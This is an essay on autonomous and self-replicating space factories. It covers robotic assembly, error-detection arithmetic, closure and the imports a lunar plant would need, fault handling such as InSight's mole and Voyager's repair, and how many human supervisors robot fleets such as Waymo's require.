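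### Building from standard blocks

NASA's ARMADAS project tried the opposite approach, using very simple robots and a structure that acts as its own fixture. Each building block, called a voxel, is an open frame of carbon-fibre-reinforced plastic that Archinect's *NASA tests autonomous construction robots for future use in outer space* compares to a wire-frame soccer ball. Robots shaped like inchworms carry the blocks across the structure and put them in place. Another robot moves around inside and tightens fasteners already in the blocks, so no robot has to pick up a loose bolt.

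The robots find their position by stepping from block to block. Each foot settles into a known spot on the lattice, which resets the error to zero, so only small flaws in the blocks can add up. If a robot instead measured each placement from the last, with a typical random error of half a millimetre, it would be about five millimetres out after 100 blocks. Christine Gregg, the project's chief engineer, says in Construction Owners' *NASA tests autonomous construction robots* that reliable robots are very hard to make for "unstructured environments, like a typical construction site".

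In a laboratory test, three robots assembled 256 blocks into a structure about the size of a shed. NASA says they worked on their own and took a little over 100 hours, or about two and a half blocks an hour. Staff spread the work over several weeks of normal working days so they could watch. The test is good evidence that narrow machines can do this work under supervision, and it shows that they can build something much larger than themselves.

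According to NASA's *Automated Reconfigurable Mission Adaptive Digital Assembly Systems*, teams of simple robots can do such work at lower cost than general-purpose robots, because software handles complexity that would otherwise be in the machinery. Some of that complexity is also in the blocks, whose faces workers made in moulds and bolted together before the robots began. A lunar plant could build towers and frames for solar panels this way, but it would still need a supply of accurate blocks, and a furnace or a motor can't easily be built from identical pieces.

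### Repairs in orbit

Robotic repair in space has also worked best where designers planned for it. In 2007 the American mission Orbital Express used one satellite to refuel another and fit it with a battery and a computer. Engineers had built both satellites for the test. On the International Space Station, a two-armed Canadian robot called Dextre, controlled from the ground, replaces failed equipment boxes. In 2013 it cut safety wires, unscrewed caps and pumped liquid into a mock fuel tank to show how a robot might refuel a satellite that was not designed for refueling.

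In 2020 Northrop Grumman docked a spacecraft to Intelsat 901, a communications satellite with no docking port, by gripping the inside of its engine nozzle. The spacecraft made no repairs, but took over steering because the satellite was running low on fuel. In 2024 NASA cancelled a more ambitious mission to refuel an old Earth-observation satellite, citing technical problems, cost, delays, and declining interest in refuelling satellites that weren't designed for it.

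Astronauts have repaired hardware that was much less convenient to work on. In 2009, a stripped screw held a handrail in place in front of a broken instrument on the Hubble telescope. An astronaut pulled the handrail off by hand after engineers on the ground had worked out that this was safe.

The robot missions suggest that robots should replace whole units of lunar machinery instead of repairing them. If a digger's motor sits in a box with one plug and two large bolts, a narrow robot can replace the box without knowing what went wrong. The plant then needs a spare box for every kind of failure, and dust or a bent frame can still prevent the robot from removing the old one.

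### Why noticing mistakes matters as much as skill

Small failure rates become serious when a job has many steps. If every step must work and each succeeds with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot would complete a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

This assumes that the robot never notices a mistake. Suppose it notices a fraction q of its failures and retries those steps until they succeed. The chance of completing the job becomes

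P = [p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))]ⁿ

If each attempt at a step succeeds 99% of the time and the robot notices 99% of its failures, one attempt in 10,000 leaves an unnoticed fault. The robot then completes all 1,000 steps about 90% of the time, and needs only ten extra attempts on average.

| Success per attempt | Failures noticed and retried | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 0.004% |
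| 99.9% | None | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 89% |

Detecting nine out of ten failures helps a robot about as much as failing a tenth as often. A robot that gets one step in ten wrong can therefore match a skilled one if it almost always detects its errors.

In experiments, robots do worse on longer tasks and better when they can retry. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports 540 attempts at RoboDojo's simulated tasks and attributes a large part of the failures to task length. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a system that had seen one demonstration of each task succeeded 31.2% of the time when limited to 60 commands and 47.2% when limited to 240. The paper credits the improvement to the system's ability to recover from failures.

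Robots cannot yet reliably detect when a step has failed. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model that plans tasks for its robots, correctly identifies how far a task has progressed, in bands of 20%, only 57.4% of the time. It is better at identifying when an action should end, at 91.3%. Even if a robot noticed failed steps at that higher rate and retried them, with 99% success per attempt it would complete 1,000 steps only about 42% of the time. Simple sensors may do better for particular steps. A switch that closes when a plug is fully in place needs no intelligence, but an engineer has to fit one wherever it might be needed.

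Retrying also works only if the failure did no damage. If 5% of the failures the robot notices leave a stripped thread or a broken part, the 90% in the example falls to about 55%. Failures with a shared cause are even worse. A robot with a bent finger may fail the same step a hundred times in a row, so the formula is wrong to assume that attempts are independent.

Factories reduce losses from hidden faults by testing parts of a product before joining them. Suppose a machine consists of ten units that each take 100 steps to build. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and 99% of failures are detected, about one unit in a hundred contains a hidden fault. Without unit tests, the factory would lose about one complete machine in ten. If it tests every unit and the test works, it discards only the faulty units.

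## How much of their own equipment could machines make?

Assembly robots on Earth get their parts from thousands of factories. A lunar plant would have to make most of its parts itself, along with the machines that make them. In theory, a machine can build a complete copy of itself without understanding what it is doing. Nobody has yet built one that does so from raw materials, and most designs still depend on electronics and other small parts from Earth.

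### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to reproduce. His answer has four components:

- a constructor, which can build any machine that a set of instructions describes
- a copier, which duplicates the instructions
- a controller, which switches the constructor and the copier on and off
- a description, which contains the instructions for building the other three.

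The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which copies the description into the new machine. The new machine now has all four components and can repeat the process.

The machine both reads its description and copies it. If it could only read, the description would have to include instructions for making the description, then instructions for making those instructions, and so on forever. The copier avoids this by duplicating the description tape without interpreting it.

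Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, compares each component of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine to part of a living cell in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020). The constructor corresponds to ribosomes, which build proteins, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. The controller corresponds to proteins that switch genes on and off, and the description to the DNA itself. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* reproduces this way with 517 genes and no brain, so reproduction in von Neumann's sense doesn't require general intelligence.

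However, von Neumann assumed that the parts were already available. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* quotes his description of a machine floating in a container with a "practically unlimited supply" of parts, which it picks up and puts together. He later worked out the logic on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. The constructor doesn't have to obtain material there either, since it can switch any empty square to whatever state it needs.

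Bacteria also show that an organism can work with fewer genes when it gets ready-made parts. *Mycoplasma genitalium* needs so few because it is a parasite that takes many of its building blocks from its host. *Escherichia coli*, which can live on sugar and simple salts, has more than 4,000 genes.

Most self-copying machines so far have relied on parts made elsewhere. Ellery describes a Lego robot that followed a line on the floor, carrying prebuilt modules between three stations until they formed another robot. A more ambitious machine had cast plastic parts, but its motors and their controllers came from outside. He calls such machines self-assembling rather than self-replicating.

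### Four kinds of closure

Engineers measure a factory's independence by its closure, the share of its needs that it can supply itself. A lunar factory has material closure if it can get every element and chemical it uses from the site. It has parts closure if it can turn these materials into every component of its machines, including the machines that make components. It has energy closure if it can build and run enough power equipment to reproduce itself, and information closure if it holds all the information needed to direct the work.

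Energy is probably the easiest of these. Ellery takes aluminium as a demanding case and estimates that extracting a kilogram uses 350 megajoules of heat. At that rate, one megawatt could extract ten tonnes of aluminium, the weight of the whole factory he proposes, in 40 days.

Information closure is easy to overlook because information has no mass. If a technician on Earth works out why a furnace has cracked and sends new instructions, the plant has imported information it could not produce itself. A plant could make 100% of its own mass and still depend on such help every day. High closure by mass is therefore good evidence of what a plant can manufacture, but it doesn't show that the plant could run unattended.

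### NASA's 1980 lunar factory

A 1980 summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center produced the best-known design for a seed factory, the first set of equipment from which a larger industry grows. The factory would weigh 100 tonnes and produce 100 tonnes of equipment a year, enough for one copy of itself.

Paving robots first melt the soil into a basalt floor with concentrated sunlight. Mining robots bring in more soil, and chemical units separate the minerals and extract metals with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast, press and cut the parts, which robots then assemble. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) puts the total weight of the paving robots at 12 tonnes, the mining robots at 4.4 and the mobile assembly and repair robots at 4.

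A canopy of solar panels 120 metres across supplies about two megawatts. If the factory works only during the lunar day, it has about 315 megajoules for each kilogram of new equipment, slightly less than Ellery's figure for producing aluminium. The energy would be enough if much of the equipment were made of a material that takes less energy to produce, such as cast basalt, or if concentrated sunlight supplied some of the heat.

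The study also listed the materials such a factory would have to produce from lunar soil: 18 elements, 12 kinds of mineral and 11 further process chemicals, including strong acids.

According to Ellery, the study estimated that the computers would need about 300 gigabits of data and a processing speed of 15 gigabits a second to plan and schedule the work and adapt to unexpected events. An ordinary phone can now store that much data, which is less than 40 gigabytes, but no phone can run a mine, so the estimate was a poor guide to how hard the job is. The study recommended a research programme to develop the missing technologies.

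According to Ellery, the factory's designers thought that about 10% of its inventory might have to come from Earth, including electronics, motors, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call such imports "vitamins" because the factory needs them in small amounts and can't make them.

### The cost of the last few per cent

Suppose the designers did better than this and reached 96% closure by mass. If the factory grows from a mass M₀ to a mass M₁, it must import

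I = (1 − c)(M₁ − M₀)

where c is the closure. Growing from 100 tonnes to 100,000 takes 4% of 99,900 tonnes, or about 4,000 tonnes from Earth.

| Closure by mass | Imports to reach 100,000 tonnes | Imports for the next thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| 96% | 4,000 tonnes | 4 million tonnes |
| 99% | 1,000 tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 100 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |

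Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles means launching about four kilograms into low Earth orbit. Landing the 4,000 tonnes of imports would then take 160 launches of a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes to that orbit. A determined government could probably manage that over ten years, though half of the imports would have to arrive in the last year if the factory doubled annually. Growing the factory another thousandfold would take 160,000 launches.

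A fixed supply of imports would cap growth, as with the electronics in the Mercury example. With 100 tonnes of imports a year, a factory with 96% closure can make at most 2,500 tonnes of equipment a year. If the equipment lasts ten years and nobody can reuse the imported parts, the factory stops growing at 25,000 tonnes, because all the imports then go into replacements.

### Why the same parts come last

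Closure by mass, the share of their own equipment's mass that machines can make, is a poor measure of how hard the remaining parts are to make. A digger can't work without its chip, even though the chip weighs only one gram.

Chips are hard to make partly because they need extremely pure materials. Factories use silicon with roughly one foreign atom per billion and print patterns on it far finer than any mechanical tool could cut. The most advanced printing machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, weigh about 180 tonnes each, more than NASA's whole seed factory. Simple chips like those made in the 1970s need much less equipment, but still need clean rooms, pure gases and precise optics.

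Adding equipment to make a missing part can reduce closure, because the new equipment has parts of its own. Suppose a 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes of imports for each copy, including half a tonne of chips. If engineers add 50 tonnes of chip-making equipment, five tonnes of which must come from Earth, each copy will need 8.5 tonnes of imports instead of four.

Machines could make more of their own equipment if factories shared chip plants. An industry of 100,000 tonnes would contain about 500 tonnes of chips, and building ten chip plants to serve all of it would take only 50 tonnes of imports. Full closure is therefore much more plausible for a large industry with specialised sites than for one compact machine that copies itself.

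Bearings need hard steel, a lubricant that survives in a vacuum, and balls round to within a fraction of a micrometre. The equipment can be small. Ellery describes a 34-kilogram desktop factory, with a lathe accurate to about two micrometres, that produced a miniature ball-bearing assembly. A lunar plant would also have to make the steel and replace worn cutting tools.

Reagents, the chemicals that help extract a material, are a problem because no process recovers all of them. Ellery's preferred method of making metal puts a mineral oxide in molten calcium chloride at 950°C and uses an electric current to remove the oxygen. The oxygen combines with carbon from an electrode to form a gas, which the plant has to capture to recover the carbon, because carbon is scarce on the Moon. If the plant uses its reagents 100 times a year and loses 1% each time, it has to replace the equivalent of its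 entire stock every year.

Sodium and chlorine are scarce there too, so Ellery would send salt from Earth. He sees this as an advantage because people could shut down the machines by withholding the salt.

Precision tools are a separate problem because a tool's errors can carry over to the tools it makes. If each new lathe's errors are 10% larger than those of the lathe that made it, they will be 2.6 times as large after ten generations. Ellery (2025) suggests in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that precise measurement and calibration could prevent this decline.

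Nineteenth-century engineers set a good precedent by making flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy. They compared three metal plates in pairs and scraped away the high spots. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three pairs fit only if every plate is flat. A narrow machine could follow this procedure.

The usual way to improve closure is to simplify the whole design. *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) argues that the only way to achieve closure is to use fewer kinds of materials, parts and manufacturing processes. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes an extreme example, with machines built by eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods and controlled by mechanical computers. Even these machines would need supplies from Earth, and the plan includes sending enough for 3,000 of them.

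### A staged plan

Metzger and colleagues would start by landing a smaller set of advanced equipment than a self-copying factory would need. They would use it to build cruder machines, which would gradually build better ones. They compare this to starting with the technology of the 1700s and working up to the present within a few decades, with people on Earth supplying the knowledge.

The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly and maintenance. Only about 390 kilograms of this, or 5%, is electronics. The next generation of machines weighs 2.5 times as much to do the same work, because the first refinery makes poor alloys.

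| Generation | Control | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, from Earth or a lunar outpost | Arrive inside finished machines |
| 2 | People on Earth | Mostly imported in complete boxes |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90% local, chips imported |
| 4 | Machines under close supervision | 95% local |
| 5 | Machines under loose supervision | 99% local, including the first lunar chips |
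| 6 | Machines, almost entirely | 100% local |

The radio delay makes it hard for an operator on Earth to tighten a screw on the Moon by remote control. Metzger and colleagues propose that the operator work in a virtual copy of the site while the robot on the Moon imitates the operator's movements.

If the machines run at half their manufacturing capacity, the plan needs only 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. At full capacity, it needs 41 tonnes from Earth and can end with 40,000 tonnes of industry and as many as 100,000 robots. If each of those robots needed an operator around the clock, it would take several hundred thousand operators, so the larger version depends on autonomy being developed on schedule.

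The results also depend on how quickly robots can assemble things, which is still a weak point. If assembly takes three times as long as expected, the mass of equipment from Earth rises to about 83 tonnes, or the project takes six to eight years longer. If the machines have power for 40% of each lunar month instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.

Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators. They allow for breakdowns by retiring most of the equipment after each generation, usually every two years. Their model is useful mainly for showing that a small landed mass could be enough if every generation can build the next, but it can't show whether every generation can.

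They also rate how intelligent the machines must be on a scale from Moravec. A "mouse-level" robot improves at its tasks through simple rewards and penalties. A "monkey-level" robot has a mental model of the world, and a "human-level" robot reasons abstractly and can make decisions when something unexpected happens. They write that mouse-level machines are enough to complete the lunar stage, though their table lists "monkey-like" for the last generation. They reserve human-level machines for places such as Pluto, where help from Earth is hours away.

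This comes close to claiming that machines without general intelligence could finish the job. The difficult step is the fourth generation, when robots build the machines that make chips. Metzger and colleagues expect that after a few more decades of progress, robots will do this "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". A robot with the learning ability of a mouse probably could not, unless people had worked out every operation beforehand or were still helping. The plan makes a reasonable case for supervised operation, but its case for unattended operation rests mostly on the forecast that robots will improve.

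### Motors and electronics from lunar soil

Ellery has concentrated on two of the parts that NASA's designers expected to import, motors and electronics. He reasons that nearly every machine in such a factory, from a digger to a 3D printer, consists of motors and the electronics that control them, so a factory that could make both from local material would be close to making all its own robots.

His group has tested many of the pieces separately.

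| Part | Demonstrated on Earth | Proposed for the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Motor core | Printed from plastic filled with iron particles | Silicon steel and silicone plastic from lunar minerals |
| Motor coils | Etched from copper foil in a flat motor | Wire from local metal |
| Magnets | Printed rare-earth magnets in a small motor | Electromagnets with iron-alloy cores |
| Metal supply | Aluminium wire from imitation lunar soil | A complete refinery |
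| Control | A two-neuron circuit that steered a small rover | Printed computers made of vacuum tubes |
| Whole system | None | A ten-tonne factory that copies itself every three to six months |

The motors ran, but people assembled them from materials made on Earth. Coils printed from copper-filled plastic carried small currents but melted at the currents a working motor needs.

The aluminium result is closer to lunar conditions. Ellery (2025) reports in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* that his group started with imitation lunar highland soil, concentrated the aluminium-bearing mineral with magnets, and eventually produced wire for 3D printing. This laboratory demonstration doesn't show that the process could run for years without people.

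Progress has been slower than Ellery expected. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), he estimated that a working prototype similar to a self-copying printer was six years away. In 2020 his group had not yet finished a fully printed motor. His research centre, CESER, now says it has printed electric motors. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025), which has not been peer-reviewed, describes the work. A printer that makes its own motors would still need electronics, and in 2017 the group had not printed any.

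Researchers also disagree about whether chips could be made on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues want to make them there by the fifth generation. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors there is not feasible and proposes vacuum tubes instead, which need only materials such as glass, nickel and tungsten.

Tubes are far bulkier than transistors. The main processor in the Perseverance rover has about ten million transistors, and replacing each with a one-gram tube would make it weigh ten tonnes, as much as Ellery's entire factory. The paper proposes replacing conventional processors with small printed neural networks, each wired for a specific task. The two-neuron circuit shows that this works for avoiding obstacles on a desk, but nobody has shown that it works for running a refinery.

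A factory that depends on large neural networks, like those that control today's most capable robot arms, needs the chips that are hardest to make locally. Simple controllers are easier to make but can handle fewer situations. Ellery himself thinks a self-replicating space probe would need AI to function effectively. Importing the chips would be a sensible compromise for the first few doublings, because they weigh little, but importing them only postpones the problem if the industry keeps growing.

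### How close factories on Earth have come

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer designed to copy itself, can print many of its own plastic parts. According to Ellery, it can't print its metal rods, bolts, bearings, belts, wiring, motors or circuit boards, so people buy these and put the printer together. The Czech company Prusa Research runs hundreds of printers that make plastic parts for the new printers it sells, and its workers do the assembly.

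Unstaffed production is common in machine shops. During the day, people clamp blocks of metal to pallets, load the cutting tools and check the program. Overnight, the machine changes pallets and tools by itself. If a tool breaks, a sensor stops the machine until somebody arrives in the morning.

Larger factories have automated more of their work but still employ people. The New York Times reported in 2012 that 128 robot arms made electric shavers at a Philips factory in the Netherlands. Several dozen people still worked there on each shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister factory in China. In chip factories, overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines with hardly anyone in the room, yet the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, many of whom maintain the equipment and adjust the processes.

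The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots for decades. In the early 2000s it reported that part of its production could run for up to 30 days without anyone present. FANUC still employs roughly 10,000 people to design, make, sell and service its products, and it buys chips, bearings and precision gearboxes from other companies. Its robots do much of the work of making a robot from supplied parts, which is a much smaller task than making one from ore.

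Running for a month without people doesn't show that a factory could run for years without them. Suppose 5% of the working machines in a factory stop each month and need a technician. After 30 days, 95% are still working, and the technicians can repair the rest when they return. If nobody returns, fewer than 5% are working after five years.

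## What happens when something goes wrong that nobody planned for?

When a tool breaks in an unstaffed workshop at night, the machine stops because an engineer expected tools to break and fitted a sensor. A plant on the Moon or Mercury would also have faults that no engineer expected, and these are a good argument that the plant would need general intelligence.

Over years in a new place, the plant will develop faults for which nobody wrote a procedure. Somebody then has to find the cause and invent a remedy that uses the equipment on site. Nobody can list every cause and remedy in advance, so a narrow system with a fixed range of tasks can't do the whole job.

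### Why rare faults keep appearing

Testing finds common faults first and leaves the rare ones. Suppose a plant has 10,000 possible faults that its designers missed, and each happens on average once in 1,000 years. The plant will probably never have any particular fault, but it will have about ten a year in total. If people watch it for ten years and write a procedure for each new fault, they will have covered about 100 of the 10,000, and the plant will still have almost ten new ones a year.

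People find faults much faster in a large fleet than in a single plant. A fault that happens about once in 1,000 years at one plant would happen about once a year somewhere among 1,000 identical plants, so people would see 95% of such faults within three years. Mass production therefore helps narrow machines, provided that somebody works out the remedies and the new plants operate in the same conditions as the old ones. Plants that spread onto new kinds of ground would keep having new faults.

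### A probe that couldn't dig and a chip that failed

In 2019 a heat probe on NASA's InSight lander began hammering itself into the soil of Mars. The probe, nicknamed the mole, was a 40-centimetre spike with a hammer inside. It had to get at least three metres down to measure the heat flowing out of the planet. Each stroke also kicked the mole backwards, and it relied on friction with the soil to absorb this recoil.

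Spohn, Hudson and colleagues (2021) explain in *The InSight HP3 mole on Mars* that the designers had expected loose sand, and that the mole met its requirements in test soils on Earth. On Mars, it hit soil that had caked together. DLR, the German space agency that built the mole, reports in *InSight mission* (2024) that this crust was 20 centimetres thick and that data from orbit had not revealed it. The caked soil didn't close in around the mole, so there was too little friction to hold it.

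Engineers in Germany and the United States worked on the problem for almost two years. They pressed on the mole with the scoop on the lander's robotic arm and scraped soil over it, using the arm in ways they had never intended, according to JPL's *NASA InSight’s ‘Mole’ Ends Its Journey on Mars* (2021). In January 2021 the mole made 500 more strokes without progress, and the team gave up. The top of the mole was two or three centimetres below the surface.

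The mole only partly supports the argument. Its designers were wrong about the soil, as the argument predicts, but some very capable people then failed to find a remedy that worked with the hardware they had. A narrow system that abandoned the mole after a week would have missed little further digging. InSight also had only one mole and couldn't move, whereas a fleet of diggers could try somewhere else. General intelligence would help more with using what the team learned to design a different probe.

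Engineers had more success with Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977 and is now more than 24 billion kilometres away. In November 2023 it stopped sending readable data. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) reports that the team traced the problem to one memory chip, which held some of the code that prepares data for transmission. They couldn't repair the chip, and no other part of the memory had enough room for all the missing code.

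The team split the code into pieces and stored them in different places. They had to adjust the pieces so that the code still worked as a whole, and correct every reference to the old locations. They sent the first part on 18 April 2024 and learned two days later that it had worked. Scientific American reported that, after more than six months of work, every remaining science instrument was sending data again.

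No program on board could have devised this repair. But now that people have done it once, an engineer could write a program that detects a dead chip and moves its code elsewhere. Computer disks already do something similar when a small area stops working. General intelligence may be needed only until engineers have automated the repair for a fault.

### Avoiding the need for a diagnosis

Engineers can make many faults harmless without understanding them. They can restrict the environment, for example by sending diggers only to level ground without large rocks. If a digger stalls for no obvious reason, it can leave that patch and try the next one, which wastes some soil but doesn't require finding out why it stalled.

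Standard parts make it easier to carry enough spares. Suppose a plant uses ten kinds of motor, and on average one of each kind fails between deliveries. To have about a 96% chance of not running out before the next delivery, it needs four spares of each kind, or 40 in total. If all the machines use the same motor, 16 spares give it a slightly better chance. But one design fault could then stop every machine in the plant.

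A plant that makes its own machines can also throw away those it can't repair. If it produces enough equipment to double every year, but scraps 2% of its machines each month because of unexplained faults, it will still double in about 18 months. People usually can't afford to scrap expensive equipment this readily, so we may overestimate how much diagnosis a growing plant would need if we judge from experience on Earth.

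Replacing a failed machine helps only if the new one is likely to do better. A digger with a cracked gear is worth replacing with an identical one, but if the soil jammed the digger, the replacement will probably jam too, and the plant may use up all its spares without diagnosing the cause.

### Stopping and calling for help

Spacecraft already have a general response to faults they can't handle, called safe mode. The spacecraft turns off nonessential systems, keeps its power and temperature steady, and waits for instructions. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses a database of 240 safe mode events on 21 spacecraft launched since 1989, with causes grouped as hardware, software, operations, environment or unknown.

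Safe mode is a narrow skill because the spacecraft only has to recognise that something is wrong, and people do most of the rest. Pujari and colleagues count the time until the spacecraft resumes normal work, including the time spent waiting for the next scheduled radio contact, investigating the fault, and preparing and sending a correction. SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (April 2025) reported one such recovery, after the spacecraft went into safe mode during its 71st close approach to Jupiter.

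These events are fairly common even on spacecraft, which engineers test thoroughly. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post about an earlier analysis of the same 240 events, gives a spacecraft a 60% chance of entering safe mode within 200 days. If the risk is constant, that means one event about every 218 days. At that rate, a thousand machines would have four or five stops a day in total.

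A spacecraft coasting between planets can often wait for days without damage. But if a furnace stops, the metal inside may solidify and ruin the furnace, and a stopped lunar digger still needs heat to survive two weeks of night. Some machines would therefore need a separate shutdown procedure for each stage of their work. If nobody is on call, even a safe stop ends the work permanently unless the machine can restart itself or another machine can replace it.

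### How many people a fleet needs

The number of people who must be on shift to help a fleet follows from three figures. If there are N machines and each needs help once every T hours, the fleet needs help N/T times an hour. If each intervention takes t hours of one person's time, then

people on shift = N × t / T

A fleet of 1,000 machines that each need a 15-minute intervention every 50 hours would need five people on shift (1,000 × 0.25 / 50). Rare faults can require more people than frequent ones if they take long enough to fix. If each machine had a fault only once every 218 days, but each fault took 100 hours of work to resolve, the same fleet would need 19 people on shift.

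After twenty doublings, the fleet would have about a billion machines and need 5.2 million people on shift at any time. Covering those shifts day and night with people working 40-hour weeks would take about 22 million employees. A rich world might manage this for productive machines on the Moon, if most of the helpers could work on Earth. Ten more doublings would require 22 billion employees, which is far more than the number of people alive.

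If each machine's intervention rate halved every time the number of machines doubled, five people would still be enough, but each machine would eventually need help only once every 52 million hours, or about 6,000 years. Smaller reductions in the rate would still save a lot of work.

| Fall in the intervention rate at each doubling | People on shift after twenty doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 million |
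| 20% | 60,000 |
| 30% | 4,200 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 50% | 5 |

Whether supervised operation can grow this far therefore depends on how quickly people remove the causes of interventions. Each software fix helps every machine at once, so early improvements may be large. Later improvements may be much harder, because each remaining fault causes only a tiny share of the interventions.

### Remote help for driverless cars

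Mining companies rarely publish how often people help their trucks, but some figures are available for driverless taxis. The American company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress.

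Waymo's assistants advise its cars but don't drive them. When a car's software is unsure what to do, perhaps because something is blocking the road, it sends a request. An assistant might suggest a path around the obstacle, and the software decides whether to take it. Aurora's trucks work in a similar way, and if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

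The 70 assistants are only a small part of the staff who support the fleet. Waymo also relies on mechanics, electricians, cleaners and depot workers. A lunar plant would need machines to do all of these jobs.

The two letters were replies to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often people step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies. The number of assistants gives only a rough upper limit on how often this happens. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 assistants working without pause could give one answer for every two miles driven. If they are idle most of the time, the true figure might be one answer for every hundred miles.

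The report also describes a case in which, according to federal investigators, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a human assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car followed the unsafe advice even though companies say their software ignores such advice.

The staffing rule also gives only an average, and a single cause can make many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for an assistant to confirm. So many requests came at once that answers were late, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over.

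The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This threatened the connection between the robotaxis requesting help and the people answering them. Stanford CIS, a research centre that studies technology and the law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others and that assistants who help each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

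If all 1,000 machines in the earlier example needed help at once, five people would take 50 hours to help them all. On the Moon, a solar storm or a faulty batch of motors could cause this. Waymo's engineers prepared its cars for regional power cuts only after one had caused problems, with a software update that tells the cars about the outage so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

Crashes in Los Angeles County show that incidents can increase even while machines improve. Waymo reported 69 crashes there in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Over 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that crashes per mile fell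 as the fleet grew. But someone still has to deal with the police, the passengers and the tow truck after each crash, so that work grew.

The cars' overall safety record is good. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* cites Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. An independent study of a smaller sample found an 81% reduction. These figures come from selected cities where it rarely snows. They are strong evidence that supervised operation can work in unpredictable public places, but the cars could call on people for help throughout.

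### Help across a long distance

A supervisor on Earth can help a machine on another world only as fast as radio signals travel. Even on Earth, the delay between driverless cars and their remote assistants averages between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds each way. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters less when the assistant only gives advice, because the car remains in control while it waits.

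A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to ten miles an hour. A vehicle on the Moon moving at that speed would travel almost 12 metres before an operator on Earth could see an obstacle and stop it. NASA plans to drive its digging robot at 30 centimetres a second, and at that speed it would travel about 80 centimetres. These distances ignore the operator's reaction time. Slow driving is clearly possible, since a Soviet team on Earth steered the Lunokhod 2 rover for about 39 kilometres across the Moon in 1973.

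Contact is harder to control. Suppose an operator lowers a part at one millimetre a second, using an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre. If the part touches something, the arm's commanded position advances another 2.6 millimetres before the operator sees the contact and the stop command arrives. The arm is then pressing with 520 newtons. The robot therefore needs its own program to stop at the first touch. The operator can then decide what to do next, which requires judgement.

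A message to Mars and back takes about six to 45 minutes, depending on where the planets are, and one to Mercury takes roughly nine to 25. If a repair needs 50 exchanges of pictures and commands, the delay adds about two minutes on the Moon and almost 17 hours where the round trip takes 20 minutes. The supervisor can help other machines while waiting, so the delay mostly wastes machine time rather than requiring extra staff.

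People on Earth could still diagnose faults in machines on Mercury, change plans and send new software, as they did for Voyager. The machines would have to handle anything urgent themselves. They would also need to work unattended, or stop safely, whenever the Sun came between Mercury and Earth and interrupted the radio link, unless a relay satellite could pass signals around the Sun.

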